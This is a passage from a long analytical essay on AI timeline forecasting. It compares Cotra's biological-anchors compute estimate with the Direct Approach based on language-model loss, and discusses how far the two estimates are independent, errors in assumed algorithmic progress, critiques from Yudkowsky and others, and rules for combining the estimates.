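Text length plays a similar role to Cotra's effective horizon length H. Both are guesses about how long a transformative model must be able to work coherently, and Barnett also calls his guess a horizon length. At a reading speed of 3.5 words a second, a 5,600-token paper takes 20 minutes to read, which is close to the boundary between Cotra's short and medium ranges. Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens corresponds to about 7 minutes to 13 hours of reading.

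But the two lengths enter the calculations differently. Cotra's H sets the length of each training example. In the Direct Approach, every training example is a single token, whatever the task. The text length sets how accurate the model must become, and compute grows as the 6.5th power of that length. A tenfold longer horizon raises Cotra's estimate by one order of magnitude, while a tenfold longer text raises Barnett and Besiroglu's by six and a half orders of magnitude. If their text had to be as long as a year of reading, the formula would give about 1e60 FLOP, compared with Cotra's long-horizon median of 1e38.

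The Direct Approach therefore gives a usable answer only if the required text is fairly short. A paper that takes minutes to read takes months to produce, and its text leaves out the failed experiments and abandoned drafts. One reader of Barnett's announcement made a similar point about equations, which are short even though finding them requires keeping many things in mind. If the hard part of research is in the unwritten work, a paper's length underestimates the required length.

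The third human input is the standard for human-level performance. The method estimates how closely a model can imitate the people who wrote its training text, so the standard depends on who those people were. A model that matched average internet writing would match average internet writers, so a developer who wanted a model to match scientists would need the scaling law for scientists' writing, which Barnett did not have as of 2023.

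### Does low loss mean good reasoning?

Critics objected that predicting text well is not the same as reasoning well. One reader told Barnett that language models already predict the next word better than people do, so reaching a particular loss could hardly show that a model reasons like a person. This would have been a good objection to Barnett's 2021 forecast, which extended the trend in prediction accuracy until it reached estimates of human accuracy. He later decided that the forecast had skipped over important details.

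He replied that the Direct Approach depends on whether people can tell long passages of a model's writing from a person's, and has almost nothing to do with how well people predict words. A model that reasoned badly would eventually write something a competent person would not, and a judge could use that as evidence that the writer was a model.

The reply answers the objection as stated, but the slowdown weakens the reply. With a slowdown of 53, a model meets the standard for a 5,600-token paper even though an ideal judge would identify it after about 105 tokens. Over the whole paper, the ideal judge would collect more than 50 times the evidence needed to identify the model. Some of that evidence could be a serious mistake in the argument. The method assumes that human readers overlook most of the evidence, including the parts that matter for competence. But an expert might miss many small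 oddities in word choice and still spot a false step in a proof at once. In that case, a constant slowdown would be wrong, and the loss alone would not determine whether the expert is fooled.

The fitted minimum is also uncertain. The same reader pointed out that the constant in the scaling law is the lowest loss that one kind of network can reach on one dataset, which may not equal the entropy of the text. Barnett agreed that the two could differ, for example because a model can only take in a limited amount of earlier text, but argued that they should be equal for a sufficiently flexible model.

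The difference between the fitted constant and the true entropy matters because the allowed excess loss is small. If the true entropy were 0.02 below the fitted constant, no amount of compute would bring a model of this kind down to the excess loss of 0.017 needed for the 5,600-token paper. The two published fits put the constant at 1.69 and 1.82, a gap about eight times the 0.017 threshold.

Other readers doubted that imitation leads to discovery. They argued that a model could match the existing literature without being able to add to it, as an important new paper does. One proposed testing instead whether a model given only what Newton knew before he found the laws of motion could find them. Barnett answered that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, and that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long passages, not how well it copies.

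He accepted two further limits. Science requires experiments as well as thought, so he called the assumption that good reasoners would transform the economy straight away "questionable". That assumption affects any forecast that takes human-level thinking as its target. He also had no data on how models scale on tasks closer to research than internet text.

### Extrapolating test scores

Researchers can avoid the question of what loss means by extrapolating scores on benchmarks, which test specific abilities. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-shaped curves relating compute to average scores on two broad collections of questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Its predictions for ten times more compute were off by six percentage points on average. The errors grew with larger increases in compute, and results from low-scoring models were little help in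 predicting when scores would start to climb. The trend suggested that models would pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at around 6e25 FLOP.

These estimates need far less extrapolation than the Direct Approach, but reaching human level on a benchmark shows only that a model can answer that benchmark's questions about as well as people. That ability falls well short of what a model would need to transform the economy.

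Compute is also a poor guide when algorithms are changing. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that compute-based predictions within a single family of models miss algorithmic advances between families and would therefore be too low. It instead uses release dates to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses those ratings to predict benchmark scores. This removes compute from the forecast, but the forecast again depends on human judgement through the votes.

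### Estimates that combine brains and scaling laws

Several forecasters have mixed the two approaches. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark scores. OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The small models needed far less text than that, so they did unusually well for their size, and a trend based on size alone would have underestimated the gains from scaling.

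Finnveden related each model's test scores to its loss, then used the scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues to work out the compute needed for lower losses. He put all the tests on a common scale from random guessing to the best achievable score.

He concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and that models would more likely than not reach them after five or six. That much compute would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but he expected better hardware and algorithms to bring the cost down to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. Such a model could probably automate customer service and much of the work of a personal or research assistant, but he thought it would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

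To interpret the result, Finnveden used Cotra's assumption that a network with a certain number of parameters can match people on tasks of any length if it trains on long enough examples. Finnveden estimated that number as the size at which GPT-style models would max out the benchmarks. This estimate was close to Cotra's median, which she had derived from the brain's computation.

He would still have to multiply the training compute by the horizon length to get an estimate for a transformative model. The benchmarks have a horizon of one token, about a quarter of a second of reading, while a task that requires learning over days might have a horizon 100,000 times longer. He was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent quantity.

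Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* starts from Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Dewey assumed that a network performs about 10 FLOP per parameter per input, so a network that did one second of brain computation per input would have 1e12 to 1e16 parameters. He also assumed that the brain is trained as thoroughly as its size allows, which he thought very unlikely but cautious. A network trained to make the best use of compute has to be about twice as large to match one trained to its limit, so he doubled the range to 2e12 to 2e16 parameters.

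He then used scaling laws to derive a requirement of 1e12 to 1e26 data points. He estimated that a project spending $1 billion to $100 billion on compute over the following decades could afford 1e28 to 1e34 FLOP, and concluded that it would have a reasonable chance of matching people on all but the hardest-to-train tasks. To check the scaling law, he used it to calculate how many parameters GPT-3 should have for its compute budget, and got 127 billion, compared with the actual 175 billion. This is a weak check, since OpenAI had used the same research to design GPT-3.

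Dewey's method has no separate horizon length. He thinks a brain-second is long enough for one complete step of thought, and that a model can chain these steps together. He accounts for slow or poor feedback by changing the constants in the scaling law, so tasks with rare feedback need more data for the same size of network. This is close to what Hilton and colleagues later found in their digit experiments, where longer horizons mostly raised the multiplier. By mid-2022 Dewey considered the estimate out of date because it did not take Chinchilla into account.

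Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took the compute requirement from biological anchors and rebuilt the second half of the forecast. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses Cotra's distribution for the compute needed to train AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, which has a median of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson sets a second threshold of 1e32 FLOP for AI that can do 20% of that work, weighted by economic value.

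He used brains and language models to estimate the gap between the two thresholds. GPT-3 used about 300 times GPT-2's compute, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggested five orders of magnitude. In people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. By what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, enough to cross the gap. A network ten times larger needs up to a hundred times the training compute, so this suggested about two orders of magnitude. The gap would be more than five orders of magnitude if the hardest work needs long-horizon training and the easier work does not. He settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

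In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the work speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which shortens the time to full automation. His median date is 2043, and he gives 2053 for Cotra's report, which uses the same compute requirement. The difference comes from this feedback, higher spending, and the option of using huge amounts of compute to run models that are not yet efficient. When Barnett turned off the feedback in a version of the model, the date for full automation moved from 2040 to 2053.

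The model can take a requirement from any source. One reader of Barnett's announcement entered 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP, the ends of his central range, and got dates between 2029 and 2044. When the reader assumed faster algorithmic progress, which they thought fit the data better, the range became 2027 to 2033.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter, summarised the Chinchilla study in 2022. A reader then argued that the study implied human brains are undertrained, at least on text, so a much smaller network could match them. Shah thought this was a reasonable way to update. He described it as anchoring biological scaling laws on artificial ones, whereas Cotra anchors the size of the artificial network on the brain and leaves the scaling law to be estimated separately.

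A person who read without stopping until the age of 32 would take in about 5 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount of data for a network of about 230 million parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was nowhere near human ability, so taking the comparison literally gives an absurd result. Either the brain learns far more from each word than a network does, or most of its useful training comes from the senses and from evolution. Shah raised the first possibility himself as the main counterargument, since a better learning method would follow a different scaling law.

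## Do the two kinds of estimate give independent evidence?

Barnett centred his 2023 distribution for transformative AI on about 1e32 FLOP, and the median of Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis is about 3e34. A gap of two and a half orders of magnitude is small for quantities this uncertain. Cotra's estimate starts from the brain and Barnett's from how well language models predict text. How much their rough agreement supports the estimates depends on whether the two methods could have gone wrong independently.

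### The arithmetic

Two estimates are independent if, given the true requirement, knowing the error in one does not help predict the error in the other. Independent estimates should still agree, because they are estimates of the same number. Two people who measure a room with the same stretched tape will also agree, but their measurements share the same error, so the second adds no evidence.

Suppose, for illustration only, that a bottom-up method gives a requirement of 1e34 FLOP with an error of four orders of magnitude, and a top-down method gives 1e32 with an error of three. In powers of ten, the estimates are 34 ± 4 and 32 ± 3. (The error here is one standard deviation, so each range contains the truth about two times in three.) The best weighted average of the two has this error:

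Combined error = √[A² × B² × (1 − r²) ÷ (A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B)]

A and B are the two errors, and r is the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The combined error is the square root of the fraction. When r is 0, the fraction is 144 ÷ 25 and the combined error is 2.4. When r is 0.5, the fraction is 108 ÷ 13 and the combined error is 2.9. When r is 0.75, the fraction is 63 ÷ 7 and the combined error is 3.0, no better than the top-down estimate alone.

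| Correlation | Best weight on the bottom-up estimate | Combined estimate | Combined error | Actual error for someone who assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 32.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 32.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

A correlation of 0.75 would arise if the bottom-up estimate contained every mistake in the top-down one and added some of its own. Someone who wrongly assumed the two were independent would still give the bottom-up estimate 36% of the weight and report an error of 2.4. The real error would be 3.1, slightly larger than that of the top-down estimate alone. Above 0.75 the formula gives the bottom-up estimate a negative weight, which makes sense only for someone who knows the correlation exactly.

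Whether the two estimates are independent matters only modestly for the compute requirement. Even if they were fully independent, combining them would narrow the error by only 0.6 of an order of magnitude, a factor of four. The closeness of the two figures is also weak evidence about whether they are independent. With independent errors of 4 and 3 orders of magnitude, two estimates would typically differ by about 5, and with a correlation of 0.75 they would typically differ by 2.6. A gap of 2 would be unsurprising in either case.

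### What the methods share

| Input | Biological anchors | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling regularities | How data needs grow, mainly from transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters | How prediction loss falls, from transformers of up to about 16 billion parameters |
| Human standard | A brain-sized network that learns about as well as a person | Writing that readers cannot tell from a scientist's |
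| Length of the task | Cotra's judgement about the effective horizon length | A staff poll on the length of text |
| Chip prices, spending, algorithmic progress | Cotra's projections | Epoch AI's projections |
| The brain's FLOP/s | In every hypothesis except evolution | None |
| Computation done by evolution | In one hypothesis | None |
| Loss threshold and human slowdown | None | Together they set the requirement |

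Both methods take their scaling laws from transformers trained mostly on web text, but correcting those laws can move the two estimates in opposite directions. Chinchilla raised the requirement in Cotra's formula and lowered the top-down estimate. Errors that move the estimates in opposite directions partly cancel, which makes the two more useful together.

Epoch AI's 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data lowered both estimates. It cut the Direct Approach's median by about two orders of magnitude, and replacing the published exponent in Cotra's formula with the refitted one cuts her requirement by about 0.8 orders of magnitude. If the two estimates in the example shared only errors of that size, the correlation between their errors would be 0.8 × 2 ÷ (4 × 3), or about 0.13, and the combined error would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5.

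So the measured scaling laws do little to reduce the independence of the two estimates. The assumptions that neither method quantifies are more worrying. Both methods assume that AI that thinks as well as people would transform the economy. If regulation or slow physical experiments delayed this, both would give dates that are too early. If AI could transform the economy while remaining much worse than people at many things, both would overestimate the requirement.

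Both also count only training computation. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do far more computation on each question (test-time compute). *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this explains much of the recent speed-up. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-5 took about 5e25 FLOP, roughly two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before.

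A commenter replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can change the scaling picture only in narrow fields. Alexander also thinks the effect is too small to matter on the scale of Cotra's forecast. But if test-time compute can replace some training, both methods overstate the training requirement, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

### What the brain adds

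The Direct Approach does not use the brain's speed or the evolutionary totals, so these could provide independent information. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that they provide no useful information about AI.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power but not the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power that knowledge saves. In his view, the brain is one data point about how much computing power evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's, and forecasters can't infer from it how much an engineer will need in a given year.

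He uses a 20-watt energy comparison to illustrate the point. He adds that people don't know how brains use computation or how the first human-level AI will, and that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two to match. In his words, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock." He thinks anyone who learned the details of both would find them so different that they would stop comparing them, so forecasters should stop now.

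In the formula, this argument concerns A, the size of the bottom-up error. The bottom-up errors could be independent of the top-down ones and still be too large for the bottom-up estimate to be useful. If the bottom-up error were ten orders of magnitude instead of four, adding that estimate would reduce the combined error only from 3.0 to 2.9, even with no correlation.

Yudkowsky also expects biological estimates to be consistently too high, so averaging them would not remove the error. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation done by evolving brains, got roughly 1e43 operations, and concluded that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky thought the figure was bound to be too high, because it was the computation needed by people who had no idea how to design a mind. He expected the same of the estimate for training a 300-trillion-parameter network by gradient descent, since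 researchers look for methods that need less computation and rarely lose knowledge they have gained.

Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report doesn't assume deep learning will be the method that succeeds. He argued that by the time one expensive route becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit. He also found it hard to see how the total computation used by evolution could be irrelevant, because people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

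Yudkowsky had anticipated this. An upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive route works, and he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. Later evidence favours Karnofsky on this point. Developers have taken models with the same basic design far beyond GPT-3, although they also used a great deal of reinforcement learning. Alexander judges that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning.

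A commenter on Karnofsky's reply objected that evolution and human researchers take different paths through the space of possible minds, so anyone who uses one path to predict the other has to show that they are correlated. A second commenter answered that they are, because researchers can study what evolution produced and partly copy it, as DeepMind does deliberately. Karnofsky added that the evolution anchor is a minor part of the report. In his view, showing that two processes are very different does not refute a guess that the second will need no more computation than the first.

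The defence works better for an upper limit than for a median. Cotra made the upper-limit argument, but she also saw distortions in her model that pushed its probabilities up, and she ended up treating the result as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. Yudkowsky's objection weakens that reading most. His objection also adds to the doubts David Schneider-Joseph raised on Astral Codex Ten about the brain-to-machine penalty.

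Biology does provide an example of a working general intelligence of known size, which loss curves cannot. The Direct Approach could fail because the fitted minimum loss differs slightly from the true entropy of text, but nothing about a brain depends on that constant. The Direct Approach's central example also implies a network a quarter the size of Cotra's. This mildly supports both estimates, since a factor of four is small compared with the top-down range for the number of parameters, which covers about eight orders of magnitude.

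### The algorithmic-progress error

The forecast's first six years test the inputs that turn FLOP into dates. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's takeoff model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, and Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast. Neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs, which added somewhat to the growth in compute. The large error was in algorithmic progress, not spending or chip prices. They assumed 30% a year, which reduces the compute needed for a fixed result to about three quarters each year, but the measured rate was 200%, which reduces it to a third.

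Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The 2019 classifier matched the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012, with about 44 times less training compute, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. She also cited software for linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem, where solving times on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months. Her third source was a 2013 survey of six fields, which Paul Christiano read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

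She then lengthened the halving time to two or three years, because she reasoned that researchers had optimised directly for those narrow benchmarks, whereas nobody could optimise directly for a transformative task that no model could yet do. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step.

A halving time of 16 months means growth of about 68% a year, so her adjustment accounts for roughly 30% of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the studies. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress varies by a factor of ten with task difficulty. Researchers had already found the easy improvements for matching AlexNet but had far more left to gain at the frontier.

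Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates gives 2030 for human-level AI. The two illustrative requirements can again be used to show why the error would affect both kinds of estimate. The calculation assumes that the largest training run in 2020 used 1e23 FLOP and that effective compute then grows at a constant rate, either the 3.6-fold a year that Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected or the 10.7-fold that Epoch AI measured.

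| Requirement | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1e34 FLOP | 2040 | 2031 |
| 1e32 FLOP | 2036 | 2029 |

(Cotra's own median is later than 2040 because growth slows down in her model. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the growth in raw compute that Epoch AI measured. The two figures may coincide, but Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply out to only about 2.5, so the shortfall may be larger than he states.)

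With the slower growth rate, the two methods give dates four years apart, but this closeness doesn't show that the dates are reliable, because both are seven to nine years later than the faster rate implies. If a forecaster in 2020 had allowed for an error about this large in the growth rate, the errors in the two dates would have a correlation of about 0.6, even if the errors in the two requirements were fully independent. Combining the dates would then reduce the error only from 9.2 years to 9.0, so the second method would add almost nothing.

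The Direct Approach is just as sensitive to the projections it uses, since its median moved by 29 years when Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced them with other people's.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, noticed in 2022 that Cotra had used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the falling price of compute. He concluded that her model was overconfident and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. According to Alexander, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Using a range for each rate might have shown how much the forecast date depended on it.

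The right rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain, partly because the term can mean different things. Epoch AI's threefold rate describes training at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level the best models have already reached, which Shah estimates at about 10 to 30 times a year. Using the catch-up rate to predict when the frontier will reach a new level would give dates that are too early, whichever method produced the estimate of required compute.

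A faster growth rate also makes the choice of anchor less important. The medians of the short and long horizon hypotheses are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 13 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 7 at 10.7-fold. Seven years is still a large difference for a forecast that now points to around 2030, though Alexander says the differences between horizons hardly matter.

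He also thinks the evidence has ruled out the hypothesis with horizons of seconds, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds. Here he is confusing METR's time horizon with H.

### Did averaging the anchors help?

Alexander credits Cotra with good method because she tried many anchors and gave more weight to the plausible ones, and the extremes roughly cancelled out. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. Averaging removes noise when several methods measure the same thing. It also helps when a forecaster is unsure which of several hypotheses is right, but only if the thinking that produced the hypotheses is sound.

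In an admittedly exaggerated analogy, the post describes an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of an alien landing. Their effects on the forecast cancel out, but a prime minister would be right to distrust the other 80%. The evolution anchor, more than 90% of which comes from nematodes, corresponds to those two predictions, as a sign that something is wrong with the forecaster.

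The argument applies to only some of the inputs. K and α came from measurements on neural networks, so flaws in the nematode count don't affect them. The horizon range and the brain-to-machine penalty came from loose analogies of the same kind as the evolution anchor, so doubts about one are a reason to doubt the others. The horizon range and the penalty are also among the largest sources of uncertainty in the formula.

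The post concludes that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's was much better. Alexander agrees that Yudkowsky's reasoning was basically right about the direction. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find something else, but he gave no date. A commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed out that in 2017 he had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. The commenter doubted that Cotra's forecast had aged worse. Yudkowsky answered that admitting ignorance is better than publishing numbers based on false premises, and that he had named a direction only because people insisted on one.

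### Were the inputs tuned to a respectable date?

Charles Platt's half-joking law holds that AI forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Open Philanthropy explains that the compute requirement halves every two to three years, an input that turned out to be badly wrong. Yudkowsky replies that he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" allowed the model to hit thirty years so exactly.

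Karnofsky replied that his median was forty years and that several people he knew had drawn medians of fifteen years or less from the same report. He also thought a trend line through past forecasts would predict a date more than thirty years away. A commenter fitted one and found that it did, although the line came much closer to Platt's thirty years when the commenter excluded forecasts for dates after 2100.

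It's unclear from Cotra's notes on algorithmic progress whether she chose her adjustment to get a later date. She knew of only two systematic studies, so she had little evidence to pick from, and she openly described the adjustment and invited readers to change it. But without it, the 2040 date in the example above would be about three years earlier, which is a third of the total miss. Karnofsky also wrote that he and Cotra both tended to make their estimates more conservative because they felt the burden of proof was on short timelines, which is enough to explain a lean towards later dates without a hidden motive.

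Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* asked former insiders to contradict his belief that Open Philanthropy had held, funded and promoted the view that AI was thirty or more years away. One reply accepted about thirty years as a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020, but denied that it had set out to promote that view. Two other Open Philanthropy reports gave different dates, one much later and one (Davidson's) much earlier. A person who had helped build Davidson's model wrote that its basic version existed by December 2021, well before ChatGPT made short timelines respectable.

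Others described a group whose members often privately held shorter timelines than Cotra's. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to the copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported a 2017 exercise with eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median dates for human-level AI ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. This makes it unlikely that Cotra was simply repeating what those around her believed, though she could still have leaned towards what outsiders would find reasonable.

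Outside forecasters were much further off on at least one input, the cost of training runs. Cotra's report predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. According to one commenter, the forecasters with strong track records in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. The commenter took this as a sign that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and suggested that such forecasters might also have learned which kinds of disagreement a funder would welcome.

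Kokotajlo recalled in the same exchange that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to the value he thought correct, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that the intuition came first if the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people generally fit models to their intuitions and said that his own intuitions still played a central role.

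If forecasters who share an outlook adjust their inputs until the date looks sensible, their errors will be correlated even when their methods share no inputs. Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040, Davidson's in 2023 was 2043, and Barnett's in 2023, after allowing for delays, was about 2045. Shared expectations could explain why these dates are so close, but so could shared inputs, since Davidson took his compute requirement from Cotra and all three used similar projections of spending and algorithmic progress.

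## How can the two kinds of estimate be combined?

Before combining the two estimates, a forecaster has to state both for the same year's algorithms. Cotra's 3e34 FLOP for the medium horizon assumes 2020 algorithms, while Barnett's 1e32 assumes those of 2023. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in Astral Codex Ten's comparison, three years of progress would cut Cotra's figure 27-fold, to about 1e33 FLOP, and close more than half of the gap in orders of magnitude. At the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, her figure would only halve.

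The answer then depends on the rule for combining the two estimates. Suppose again that the bottom-up estimate is 34 ± 4 and the top-down estimate is 32 ± 3, in powers of ten, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Centre | Error | Chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough | Chance that 1e40 FLOP is too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 33.0 | 3.7 | 8% | 4% |
| Multiplication | 32.7 | 2.4 | 2% | 0.1% |
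| Equally weighted logarithmic pool | 32.7 | 3.4 | 8% | 2% |
| Lower of the two | 30.8 | 2.8 | 15% | under 0.1% |

The first three rules give nearly the same centre, but multiplication leaves much less probability at the extremes. That affects the forecast because the probability of very early dates depends on the chance that a small amount of compute is enough.

### Weighted mixtures

A mixture takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the estimates give to each requirement. Each estimate's weight is the credence, or degree of belief, that it is right and the others are wrong. Cotra combines her six hypotheses this way.

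The squared error of an equal mixture is the average of the two squared errors plus the square of half the distance between the centres. Here that is 12.5 + 1 = 13.5, so the mixture's error is 3.7. Agreement between the estimates doesn't make the mixture narrower, because mixing two identical estimates gives the same estimate.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, criticised it mainly for averaging the results of her frameworks. With the inputs Cotra favours, the frameworks contradict one another, although in principle they all measure the same quantity. He called the averaging pragmatic and humble but thought it threw away information, because it never requires the frameworks to agree. He argued that a purely Bayesian forecaster with several uncertain measurements of one quantity would multiply the probabilities that the measurements give to each possible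 value, then rescale the results to sum to one.

Multiplying the estimates gives an odd result when they are far apart. Cotra's short and long horizon hypotheses have medians of about 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP. If each had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, multiplying them would give about 3e34 FLOP with a standard deviation of only 1.1. Yet 3e34 is more than two of the original standard deviations from both medians, so it is unlikely under either hypothesis. Roodman acknowledged that this was weird and explained that the result centres on the least unlikely value. He offered the mathematics mainly as a reason to ask what could reconcile the frameworks, and didn't insist on applying it mechanically.

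The readers who replied to Roodman's review sided with Cotra. One pointed out that multiplying the short and long horizons is meaningless because they can't both describe the first transformative model. Multiplying them would make sense if the anchors were separate sources of information about one fact, but Cotra uses them as competing hypotheses about what will happen. Another noted that she regards the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. If she had meant it as a best estimate, she could have divided it by how much she expected engineers to outdo evolution.

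The replies are right about the six hypotheses, but a hypothesis in a mixture should still lose weight when its prediction fails. If Cotra's weights reflected her correction for the absence of TAI, the lifetime anchor's weight would fall from 5% to 3.6% and the short horizon's from 20% to 18.7%.

A mixture of the bottom-up and top-down estimates is harder to justify, because they aren't mutually exclusive in the same way. A brain-sized network could be transformative and also write papers that nobody can distinguish from a scientist's. Mixing them makes sense for someone who thinks one method is sound and the other worthless, but doesn't know which.

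### Multiplication and logarithmic pools

Roodman's rule is easier to justify here than among the anchors, because both methods can be read as measurements of the same compute requirement. The rule weights each estimate by its precision, one divided by the squared error. The precisions are 1/16 and 1/9, so the bottom-up estimate gets 36% of the weight. The rule is correct if the two errors are independent and both forecasters judged the size of their errors correctly.

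Multiplying the published distributions would also count the absence of transformative AI (TAI) so far as evidence twice. Cotra lowers the probability of small compute requirements because nobody has built TAI yet, and the Direct Approach makes a similar correction. Barnett and Besiroglu modelled the arrival of TAI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. They chose this over deleting everything below the largest training run so far, about 1e25 FLOP, because the probability would then jump abruptly from zero. Epoch AI's interactive model updates on eight years without TAI at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one year at 1e25.

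A logarithmic pool avoids this. The forecaster raises each distribution to a power, multiplies the results and rescales the product. When the powers add up to one, as they do with one half each, any evidence that both distributions include counts once. The drawback is that combining two independent estimates no longer reduces the error, which is why the error in the table is 3.4 instead of 2.4. An equally weighted pool is justified when the two methods rest on mostly the same information, or when nobody knows how much they share.

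Powers between one half and one cover the cases in between. With a power of about 0.7 on each estimate, the pool's error is 2.9, the same as that of the best weighted average when the correlation is 0.5. Choosing the power therefore takes the same judgement about shared errors as choosing a correlation.

### One model that takes all the evidence

Roodman ended up favouring a single framework that fuses elements of several of Cotra's. It has two levels of training. On the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters, much as an animal learns while it grows up. On the upper level, a search looks for good hyperparameters, which are the design choices that stay fixed during a training run. AI researchers do this search by experiment, and evolution did it by natural selection. Each step of the search takes a full training run on the lower level, so in the simplest version:

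Total FLOP = design steps × FLOP per training run

In these terms, the lifetime and evolution anchors are compatible. The lifetime anchor's raw figure of 1e24 FLOP covers one training run for an existing design, while the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP also includes the search for the design. How much searching engineers have to do is still uncertain. One reader of Cotra's report guessed that they would need only 10 to 100 full runs. That would put the total at 10 to 100 times the lifetime anchor, which has just 5% of Cotra's weight, and would make timelines much shorter.

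This shifts the disagreement to the number of design steps, which could be anything from one to the equivalent of 1e17 human upbringings. The model is still an improvement, because people can find evidence about that number, such as how many experiments a laboratory runs before a successful large model, but can do little to test a 5% weight on one anchor and a 10% weight on another.

In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo also favours a single model over averaging. He describes a forecaster who gets one date from Cotra's model and another from the growth trend of the world economy, then settles on the midpoint. He thinks the forecaster should adjust Cotra's model instead.

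The main advantage of using a single model is that it accounts for the inputs the two estimates share. A forecaster who averages two dates has to guess how much errors in the estimates of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress affect both. In a single model, each simulated future applies one rate of algorithmic progress to both the brain-based and loss-based requirements, so the calculation produces the correlation between them. Davidson's takeoff model can already accept a requirement from either method, though no published version uses both at once with an explicit account of what they share.

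A joint model could also be tested sooner, because it would forecast loss and benchmark scores as intermediate steps. Barnett and Besiroglu object that models built on biological milestones usually forecast only human-level AI, with no intermediate steps to check against past results.

But people who share a model can still disagree. In the written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), Cotra and Kokotajlo both forecast from a compute-centric model like the one in her report, and one of the dialogue's two parts is about their differences. Relying on a single model also means that if compute matters less than its builder assumed, there is no second method to reveal the error.

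### Treating the estimates as bounds

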